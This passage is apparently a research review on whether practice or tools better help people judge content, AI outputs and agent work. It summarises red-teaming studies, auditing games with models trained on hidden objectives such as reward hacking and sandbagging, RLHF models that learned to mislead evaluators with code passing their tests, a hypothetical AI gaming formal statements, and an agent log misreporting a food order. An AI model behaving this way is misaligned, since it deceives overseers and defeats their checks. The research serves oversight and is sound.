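These results suggest a simple test of whether the policy itself limits moderators' accuracy. A platform could take posts that its moderators got "wrong" and give them to several experienced people, with all the context and no time pressure. If they agree with each other, the original moderators probably lacked skill, time or evidence. If they disagree, the policy needs revising. An organisation that asks people to rate AI outputs as "harmful" or "unhelpful" could run the same test.

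Language models also depend on the rule. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether they can recognise reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. The models' agreement with the majority vote of human annotators was often low. WildGuard, a safety model from 2024, had the lowest accuracy, at 37%.

This is partly because the researchers counted WildGuard's harm flags as judgements that the slur was derogatory. Some other systems identified reclaimed use reasonably accurately but still tended to treat it as hateful or toxic. A human moderator who understood the post but had to follow a policy banning every use of a slur would make the same apparent mistake. A clear rule can therefore produce high agreement even if it is a bad rule.

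Human labels are also an unreliable standard for judging the models. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gordon and colleagues on a popular test for toxic comments. One model's area under the curve on this test fell from 0.95 to 0.73 after an adjustment for how consistently each annotator labelled.

### What platforms report

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on their moderators' training and language expertise, and on accuracy. The European Commission describes the accuracy figures as covering automated moderation, so they don't measure how often human moderators are wrong.

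The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. In its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023, TikTok defined accuracy as the share of appealed videos and ads that it didn't reinstate, which was about 94%. For the last quarter of that year, it defined accuracy as the share for which the original decision stood, which was 98.6%. By the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for its "moderation systems".

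The change in definition could account for most of the improvement. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, users appeal 50 of the removals, and the platform reinstates three of those videos. Accuracy is 94% by the first definition. It is 99.7% by the second, if removals that nobody appealed count as having stood. Neither definition covers harmful videos that the platform left up, so neither measures the hit rate.

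Other platforms' figures measure different things again:

- Snap notes that it may overturn a correct decision because its policy has changed since, so not every reversal is an error.
- On X, 99.75% of the hate speech posts removed in a 2024 report needed a human moderator, according to Park and colleagues. TikTok's figure of 94.1% without human review covers every kind of violation, so the two companies may differ less than it appears.
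- Meta publishes the estimated prevalence of banned content, which depends on how much people post and how much the company catches.

Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. TikTok reported 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025 and, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026), 112 million in the second half. Its EU audience grew only about 5% between the two reports, so TikTok probably changed what it counted.

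Staffing figures have similar problems. TikTok's latest report listed 3,738 moderators for the EU, 41% fewer than in October 2024. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) found that TikTok and Meta broke down their EU teams by language but noted that staff elsewhere also covered languages such as Spanish. Google instead counted people who evaluated content in each of the EU's 24 official languages across five groups of products.

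Language is probably the most important domain skill in moderation. TikTok has said that some problems are so local that they require deep knowledge of a culture's terms and context (Euronews, 2024). A count of moderators who speak a language doesn't show whether they have that knowledge. Platforms published their first transparency reports using a common EU template in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template should make the reports easier to compare, but the success rate of appeals still won't measure moderators' skill.

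*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (eucrim, 2026) reports that independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Platforms could still be 99% accurate overall, because people mostly dispute doubtful decisions. But the figure suggests that many of the hardest decisions could have gone either way.

In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and improved review workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

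If the true prevalence stayed the same and the new labels are right, reviewers had previously been missing about a third of this content. They may instead have become more willing to flag posts. When prevalence is this low, one extra false alarm in every 3,000 or so acceptable posts would produce the same rise. Meta also changed the training and the workflow together, so their effects can't be separated.

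### Hiding the worst of it

Most experiments on moderators' screens test ways to protect moderators from the material they review, a goal that barely arises in the other fields. Moderators can develop lasting psychological problems, and Park and colleagues note that the strain drives some to leave. The platform then loses their experience, so a screen that protects moderators may also preserve skill.

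Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested whether blurring images would help. Each crowd worker used one of six interface designs to sort nine images as sexual, graphic, safe or other. Some had a fixed blur. Others started with a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, or remove from a small area by clicking on it or moving the mouse over it.

| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel "emotionally drained" by this work |
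|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 points | 18% |

A fixed blur hides evidence, so it lowers the highest accuracy any worker can reach. Letting workers hover to unblur parts of an image protected them about as well as the strong blur without reducing accuracy, because they could still see any part they needed. None of the designs significantly affected speed. Clicking took more effort than hovering, which may be why the workers who had to click were the most likely to expect exhaustion.

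The groups were small, and judging by the percentages, 12 of 30 people agreed with the statement when there was no blur and 7 of 38 when they could hover. Overall exhaustion was significantly lower with hovering, but workers' comfort and their balance of good and bad feelings didn't differ significantly between designs. A session with nine images also reveals little about months of full-time moderation.

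The researchers also removed every image that was hard to categorise, and they asked workers to use their own judgement instead of a platform's policy. This made accuracy easier to measure, but it excluded the borderline cases where an unclear rule would matter most. Hovering might work less well on such cases, because a moderator may need to examine the whole image to decide.

Park and colleagues tried a similar idea with text. Eighty people, split into four groups, moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments, a second saw versions that covered up the target of the hate, and a third saw versions with offensive phrases reworded more mildly. The fourth group saw comments with both changes and could click to reveal the originals.

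Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and the two groups with milder wording caught slightly more of the hate speech. In interviews, participants described the tool as a buffer, but the researchers measured no improvement in mood or fatigue. People who saw altered comments also rated the hate as less severe. That could affect penalties that depend on severity, even when the decision to remove a post is unaffected.

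### Deciding when to trust the classifier

A platform can also have moderators decide in advance which kinds of posts a model can handle by itself. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this with 240 crowd workers in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). Each worker had to write at least ten keyword rules and could search real comments for a word. Three groups worked with a model and wrote rules such as "if a comment contains this word and the model labels it toxic, report it". All three could see what the model had predicted for the comments. Two of them also saw which words had influenced each prediction, and one of those two saw a list of the 15 words the model relied on most. A fourth group had no model and wrote simpler rules that reported every comment containing a word.

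Half the workers in each group wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data. The other half wrote rules for Reddit comments, where the model performed much worse. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

The workers' rules made the model more precise on both sites. Even an ordinary word such as "you" could make a good rule, because the model could often separate personal attacks from harmless remarks. The rules and model together also did better than rules written without a model on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. There, when the researchers applied all of each worker's rules together, workers who saw the list of 15 words did significantly worse than those with no model.

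The list seems to have misled the workers. It included a swear word that usually signalled an attack in Wikipedia comments but often appeared in harmless Reddit comments. For Reddit, more than half the workers in each group with a model chose this word for a rule, while it wasn't among the ten most popular choices in the group without a model. But the list helped people write rules faster, so a platform that measured only speed would have considered it an improvement.

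Workers' confidence did not reflect how well their rules worked. They were about as confident in the model and their rules on Reddit as on Wikipedia, even though the model made far more mistakes on Reddit. They had no figures on the model's accuracy and had to judge it by reading comments. Real moderators know their own communities better and might have noticed the mistakes. Lai and colleagues point out that moderators also usually have records of past decisions. An interface could use those records to show how often a proposed rule would have been wrong.

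## Do red-teamers and AI evaluators gain more from practice or from tools?

Red-teamers search for inputs or situations that make an AI system fail, and evaluators judge AI outputs so that developers can train or test a model. Unlike a radiologist or a moderator, who judges whichever case comes next, a red-teamer has to choose where to look. If a red-teamer finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. Researchers usually can't calculate a hit rate because they don't know how many failures exist. Instead, they count successful attempts, time how long a success takes, or plant a fault in a model and see who finds it.

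### Differences between red-teamers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to get Anthropic's chatbots to say harmful things. They used a separate model to score the most harmful reply in each of 38,961 conversations, then estimated how good each worker was at drawing out such replies. Some workers were particularly effective.

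About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, but that share measures effort, not success. Someone who succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts finds more failures than someone who succeeds in half of 20, even though the second person is much better at finding them.

The estimates don't show whether practice helped, because each worker has a single score for the whole project. Differences between workers' scores could also come from talent or motivation. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some increased their output by repeating the same attack with small changes. Paying them differently might have improved the results without any training.

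A lack of domain expertise probably limited Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming project. Some workers asked the models for dangerous technical information, but the researchers weren't sure these workers knew enough to tell whether the replies were harmful. Nobody tried to make the models write harmful code, although their training data included Python, and the researchers thought a group with more domain experts might have tried.

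People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated conversations that the original worker had also rated, and agreement among all four (kappa) was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 on a yes-or-no rating. A red-teamer's apparent skill therefore depends partly on who scores the conversations.

### Speeding up and steering the search

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured how much time a tool saved people who were trying to fool a classifier. The researchers trained the classifier to detect whether a sentence added to a story injured a character. Contractors then tried to write injurious sentences that the classifier would pass as safe. They could see the classifier's score with or without the tool, which highlighted the words that affected the score most and suggested edits. The models were tiny by current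 standards, so the exact times are mostly of historical interest.

| Classifier | Average time to find a failure without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Retrained on earlier failures | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time contractors took to find a failure by 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the retrained one. But retraining had a larger effect, so contractors took longer to find a failure in the retrained classifier with the tool than in the original without it. As a system improves, a red team may need better tools or more skill to keep finding failures at the same rate.

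The improvement didn't show up in a standard test, where the original and retrained classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries at the strict settings the researchers chose. The researchers didn't compare new contractors with experienced ones, so the study doesn't estimate the effect of practice.

A tool can also change which topics red-teamers explore. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 red-teamers computer-generated instructions that specified up to five features of each conversation, such as the rule the model should break and the kind of use to imitate. They then sorted these conversations by topic, along with conversations from two earlier projects that had used open-ended instructions. About 56% of the STAR conversations fell into three groups (gender bias, racism and medical topics), roughly as the instructions had asked. The open-ended projects also concentrated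 on a few topics, but nobody had chosen those topics in advance.

Giving people more freedom evidently doesn't guarantee a broader search. But the projects used different people and models, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that restrictive instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, a problem that resembles the expertise reversal effect.

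STAR also tested a kind of domain skill, the experience of belonging to a group that hate speech targets. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks involving that group, and they were not significantly more successful than other people. But annotators from the targeted group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other annotators. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance.

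There was no agreed right answer, so the higher rate could reflect better recognition of hate speech or a greater readiness to flag it. The annotators' written reasons suggest that recognition played a part. Those from the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Other annotators seemed more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. An organisation that can recruit only a few people with the relevant experience should probably have them judge outputs rather than write attacks.

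Software can also search for attacks itself. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same challenges and found that automation succeeded more often on most of them, especially where systematic exploration helped. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed a creative idea. If the users who automated their attempts were also better programmers, skill would explain part of automation's advantage.

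*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should help red-teamers develop expertise, not replace their judgement. It offers no experiment to support this, but its concern is similar to Bainbridge's. If software does all the easy searches, new red-teamers will have less chance to learn to do the hard ones.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

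In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four human teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model.

Four teams are too few to show whether skill or tools determined which teams succeeded. Even if the one team that failed also had the least access to the model, that match would occur by chance a quarter of the time. With many more teams, researchers would still need to assign access at random, since a team with less access might also have less experience or put in fewer hours. A team also can't audit the same model again with better tools, because it already knows the answer.

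Access can matter. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs and read replies but not inspect the model's internals, wasn't enough.

Because human teams are scarce, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

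| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one of three special prompting tools, with inputs the agent wrote | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus one of the same three tools, with varied inputs written by a second model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat plus records of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat plus a tool that altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

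The prompting tools did not help the agent until a second model took over generating good inputs. The gain therefore came as much from supplying a skill the agent lacked as from giving it more information. A human expert who already knew what to ask might gain less.

Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why useful tools failed to help. The agent sometimes ignored them, and one prompting tool went unused in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. After reading summaries of the earlier audit, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and many of those questions were about ideas from the summaries. The agent also misunderstood good evidence. It read summaries that directly described one model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but mistook this for sycophancy.

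People could fail in all of these ways, and training might help with each, but an experiment on an AI agent can't show how often people would fail. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well.

The tools worked best on the easier models. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve additions to ordinary chat lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An organisation that chose its auditing tools by trying them on easy cases could pick ones that make hard cases harder to audit.

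The scoring was also generous. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the study measured something like a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. A real auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would waste a lot of people's time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours will also help find ones that arise naturally.

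### Judging a debate

Evaluators often have to judge an AI that knows much more than they do. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so that each can expose the other's errors to a human judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the full story and could quote short extracts, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

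Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human expert. When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no clear difference.

Michael and colleagues scored each judge with a formula that rewards honest confidence and penalises long sessions:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge extended the session. A judge who immediately says 50% scores −1. One who extends the session twice and ends up 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with a person. The consultancy judges were right three-quarters of the time, but long sessions and confident mistakes lowered their average so much that they would have scored higher by saying 50% at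 the start.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates how much judges differ in each format. Converting its estimates into percentages gives a rough comparison of skill with format. In the table, a weaker judge is one standard deviation below the typical judge, and a stronger judge is one standard deviation above:

| Format | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
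| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

When the experts are human, debate helps a weaker judge by about 19 percentage points and a stronger one by about 4. A good judge can get the evidence out of a dishonest consultant with the right questions, whereas a weaker one needs an opponent to point it out. Debate seems to substitute for some of the judge's skill, much as the second model did for the auditing agent. But the study had only 19 participants and between 76 and 154 sessions in each format, so the percentages could be quite inaccurate.

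Judges had plenty of practice and learned the right answer after every session, and the group later met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Everyone had this help, so comparing debate with consultancy doesn't show how much it improved their judgement. Practice also complicates that comparison, because debates began in February 2023 and the researchers developed the consultancy format only in June, when many judges already had considerable experience of debates.

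Judges' mistakes suggest where training or a different interface might help. Judges reached the wrong answer in about 24 of the debates between people, sometimes for more than one reason. In a third of these, they stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds. An interface could prevent this by requiring another round. In 38%, they missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and training might help with this. In 46%, the honest debater didn't use important evidence, so even a perfect judge might have struggled. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a dishonest expert, which occurred in 52% of the mistakes.

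Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for dishonest GPT-4 consultants. In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Current models argue far better, so the results with human experts are probably a better guide to how judges would do against them.

The judges in this study had no prior opinion about the stories, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which people already had views. Among judges who began with mainstream views, reading a debate between AI systems raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%. Consultancy, in which judges hear from only one AI adviser, lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%, so a single persuasive adviser can evidently be worse than no help.

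### When a model learns how people check

An evaluator's skill can also lose value because the model changes. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training made wrong outputs harder to catch. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 experienced student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

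Training raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly improved the outputs. The evaluators' hit rates on wrong outputs fell sharply:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with a model trained on judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Answers, with a model trained on general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

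Evaluators worked at least as hard on programs after the model was trained, spending slightly longer (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the researchers had seen in a pilot study that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. After that training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas before it they typically failed the first one. One program from the trained model passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on their tests.

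Nine of the ten programmers in Wen and colleagues' study made more mistakes after the model's training, so any differences in skill among them gave little protection. But the study didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill, and a much better programmer might have thought of harder tests.

Practice may not be a lasting solution. An evaluator who practises on one model's errors learns which errors that model tends to make, but if developers then train the model on the evaluator's approval, it will learn to avoid or hide those errors. Tools have the same weakness, since a model can learn to satisfy any fixed set of checks that leaves something out. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, it misled people far less often. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

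### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, studied both AI assistance and practice. Raters could search the web while checking whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average rater without AI assistance.

The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' vote for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This improvement required only a good way of deciding which cases people should see, with no training or new display.

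They then tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. The best version, which showed the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict, was the only one that significantly improved accuracy. Raters using it were 73.3% accurate, 4 to 6 points better than unaided raters, depending on which of the paper's baseline figures is used. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, but barely changed it when the verdict was wrong.

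Raters who saw the evidence with the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, reaching 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, despite several warnings that the assistant might be mistaken. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The same thing happened to the radiologists who saw a probability for each disease. Both groups apparently found it easier to copy a conclusion than to check it.

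Raters who saw two opposing AI arguments did no better than unaided raters, although debate had helped the judges of the science fiction stories. Differences between the two tests could explain this. The raters saw only one argument for each side and couldn't ask questions or hear a reply. They could also look up the facts themselves, so they needed the debaters less.

The researchers later repeated the test with the same pool of raters, who now had more experience. Average unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display no longer gave a significant benefit on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence was now harmful. The estimated effect would lower a rater's accuracy from 75% to about 69%.

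Of the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing practice with tools on the same task, and practice looks at least as valuable. Practice was associated with a gain of 7.6 points, after which the best tool added little. Perhaps experienced raters were already finding the evidence that the tool had supplied, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. But the researchers didn't assign practice at random, so the gain may reflect a change in the pool of raters, such as weaker raters leaving. The 7.6-point gain was also measured on all the sentences, whereas the tool's benefit was measured on the difficult ones.

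The results so far suggest that the evidence display helps new raters more than experienced ones, so an organisation with high staff turnover might keep benefiting from it even though its experienced raters don't need it.

Pooling several people's judgements helped more than showing them evidence did. In a follow-up with the evidence display, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences, and majority votes were right on 84.5%. Combining these votes with the AI's more confident answers brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

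### Replacing the reviewer with a proof checker

In mathematics, a tool can do much of the reviewer's work. Proof checkers, such as the widely used Lean, are programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language.

A proof checker gives a much stronger check than the evaluators had in the study by Wen and colleagues. The evaluators' tests covered only a few inputs, so an incorrect program could pass them all. A formal proof has to cover every case in the statement, and the checker rejects an invalid step however persuasive the writing is. The reviewer doesn't need to follow a long argument or stay alert for mistakes in it.

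A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, one old problem is whether a box can have edges, face diagonals and a main diagonal whose lengths are all whole numbers. If someone formalizes this but forgets to require edges longer than zero, a "box" with edges of 3, 4 and 0 has face diagonals of 3, 4 and 5 and a main diagonal of 5. The checker would correctly accept this as a solution to the formal statement, even though a real box can't have an edge of length zero.

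Finding that mistake takes domain skill, because the reviewer has to understand the problem and how the formal language expresses it. This is usually easier than checking the proof, since the statement is much shorter, but it can still be hard when the statement relies on a long chain of definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong.

A good interface could make the remaining work easier by showing each definition in full, listing every assumption behind the proof, and testing the statement on small examples, which would probably reveal the flat box. It could also prompt a mathematician to approve the formal statement before an AI starts looking for a proof. Otherwise, an AI system that developers reward for accepted proofs might learn to write statements that are easy to prove and look like the intended ones.

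A proof written in ordinary language still needs a reviewer who can follow the argument, or someone to translate it into a form that a computer can check. Such translation is hard outside mathematics, because most work has no exact statement of what would make it correct. Software sometimes has one, but it can be incomplete. If the formal requirements for the club's billing program had omitted refunds, a proof checker would have accepted the faulty code.

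## Where does the review of AI agents break down?

An agent's work can run to thousands of lines of code or dozens of steps, and a mistake could be in any of them. In a survey of about 200 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Most (63%) compared the code with the requirements, but only 38% relied on automated tests and 20% logged or audited what the agent had done.

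In their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded the tests people ran, the questions they asked the agent and the edits they made. Unlike a survey, these records can show at which point reviews fail.

### Most misses came from checking the wrong thing

Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right, left a fault that the automatic checks caught in another, and left a silent fault, which passed the checks, in the third. The refund and class-times faults described earlier were both silent. One participant did nothing on their last silent-fault task, which left 71 attempts at silent-fault tasks to analyse.

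Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. The table follows the main route to a repair:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The code had a silent fault | 71 |
| The participant did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| The participant recognised the fault | 30 |
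| The participant repaired it | 26 |

In two more tasks, participants repaired the fault without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. In at least one of the two, they did so by reading the code and editing it directly.

Most of the 43 misses occurred because people did not check anything relevant to the fault. In 23, their only extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In another six, they did only the required checks. In five others, they tested for a sensible risk that was unrelated to the fault. Only five misses came from misreading good evidence, and four came from a failed repair.

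Once the programmers had chosen a relevant risk, they got through each later stage about 87% of the time. Nuclear crews seem to have more trouble understanding a problem than noticing it, but alarms and written procedures direct their attention, while the programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong.

The interface let every participant read the requirements and the code, and run the code on any input, so a perfect reviewer would have caught every fault. More skill could have prevented all 43 misses, but a better interface might have prevented many of them too. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, ran that test, and found the fault. A display that listed untested requirements could have prompted the others to do the same. Since all the participants used the same interface, the experiment can't show whether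 training or a new display would have helped more.

Some people let the agent choose what to test by asking it to write the tests or handle the edge cases. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. But an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may well write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

### Skill, luck and confidence

The 23 people who rated themselves intermediate in Python repaired 39.1% of the silent faults, compared with 16.7% for beginners and 57.1% for advanced programmers. The trend is plausible, but the six beginners made only two repairs in twelve tasks, so one more would have raised their figure to 25%. Repair rates weren't linked to experience with AI agents, which fits the radiology finding that previous use of AI tools didn't predict who gained from them.

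Success varied even more between faults than between skill levels:

| Silent fault | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Dropped members from the roster of a second class they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Kept the waitlist request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
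| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The refund fault was probably easier to find because refunds were one of the main things the function had to handle, while someone would notice the class-times fault only if they thought of a class that starts at the exact minute another ends. Each programmer got only two of these faults, so they could look good or bad depending on which two.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling hits from misses. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence on the class-times task averaged 4.1, although only one person in twelve had repaired the code. Less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident, so a manager who ordered a second review only when the first reviewer had doubts would miss most of the faults.

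Time spent was a better clue to whether a review had succeeded. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent faults they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the difference must be time spent making the repair. In successful reviews, 62% of the time passed without typing, against 43% in unsuccessful ones, presumably because people were reading and thinking. Software that measured diligence by counting keystrokes would rate the successful reviews as less diligent. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful reviews from failures.

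People had some sense of how carefully they had worked. Sixteen participants caught one silent fault and missed the other, and on a five-point scale they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because some people rate themselves highly regardless of how carefully they work.

### Feedback and visible failures

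After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. The repair rate then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). Participants still did some extra checking in about 92% of tasks, but they produced evidence of the fault in 57%, up from 42%, and recognised it in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had such evidence, up from 11 of 15. Easier tasks don't seem to explain the rise, since the researchers varied which set of tasks came first and participants repaired 14 faults in each set.

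The gain is about as large as the gap between beginners and intermediate programmers, which is impressive for so little feedback. But every participant got the feedback, so some of the gain could have come from practice with the tasks and the screen. Participants may also have learned that the experiment contained traps. One said they began to suspect this when they failed a task after feeling sure of all three, so they checked more thoroughly. Suspicion made sense in the experiment because four of the six tasks had faults. In a job where most of the agent's work is sound, the same suspicion would take much more time for each fault caught.

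Participants spotted visible failures much more easily. The failed check came with a comment that explained the problem. Comparing repair rates would be unfair, because participants could not submit a task until it passed the checks.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent got one task right in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that this single success restored people's trust. That could be right, but the 24 tasks came from twelve people and the 11 from six others, who may have been worse at finding faults.

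Overall, participants repaired about 40% of silent faults, whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the same round. This comparison is confounded because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

### A better display, the same number of catches

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) changed the interface of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that carries out tasks on the web and shows the user a long list of its steps, with screenshots.

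In an initial study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a food order when the cart had only two, and the participant believed the log.

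The researchers then tried three ways to summarise the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People used each design on different tasks, so the order could reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants' comments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make an error such as misreading a price, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than it shows that kind of error.

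For the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full list of steps. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every entry to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers they judged were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

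| Measure | Original display | New display | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to judge a wrong answer, when caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time to judge, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new display improved accuracy by two judgements out of 48, but it didn't help people catch more errors. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that they rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. With the new display, people who missed an error were also more confident that they hadn't.

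All these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the benefit could be large. The rise in misplaced confidence is barely distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

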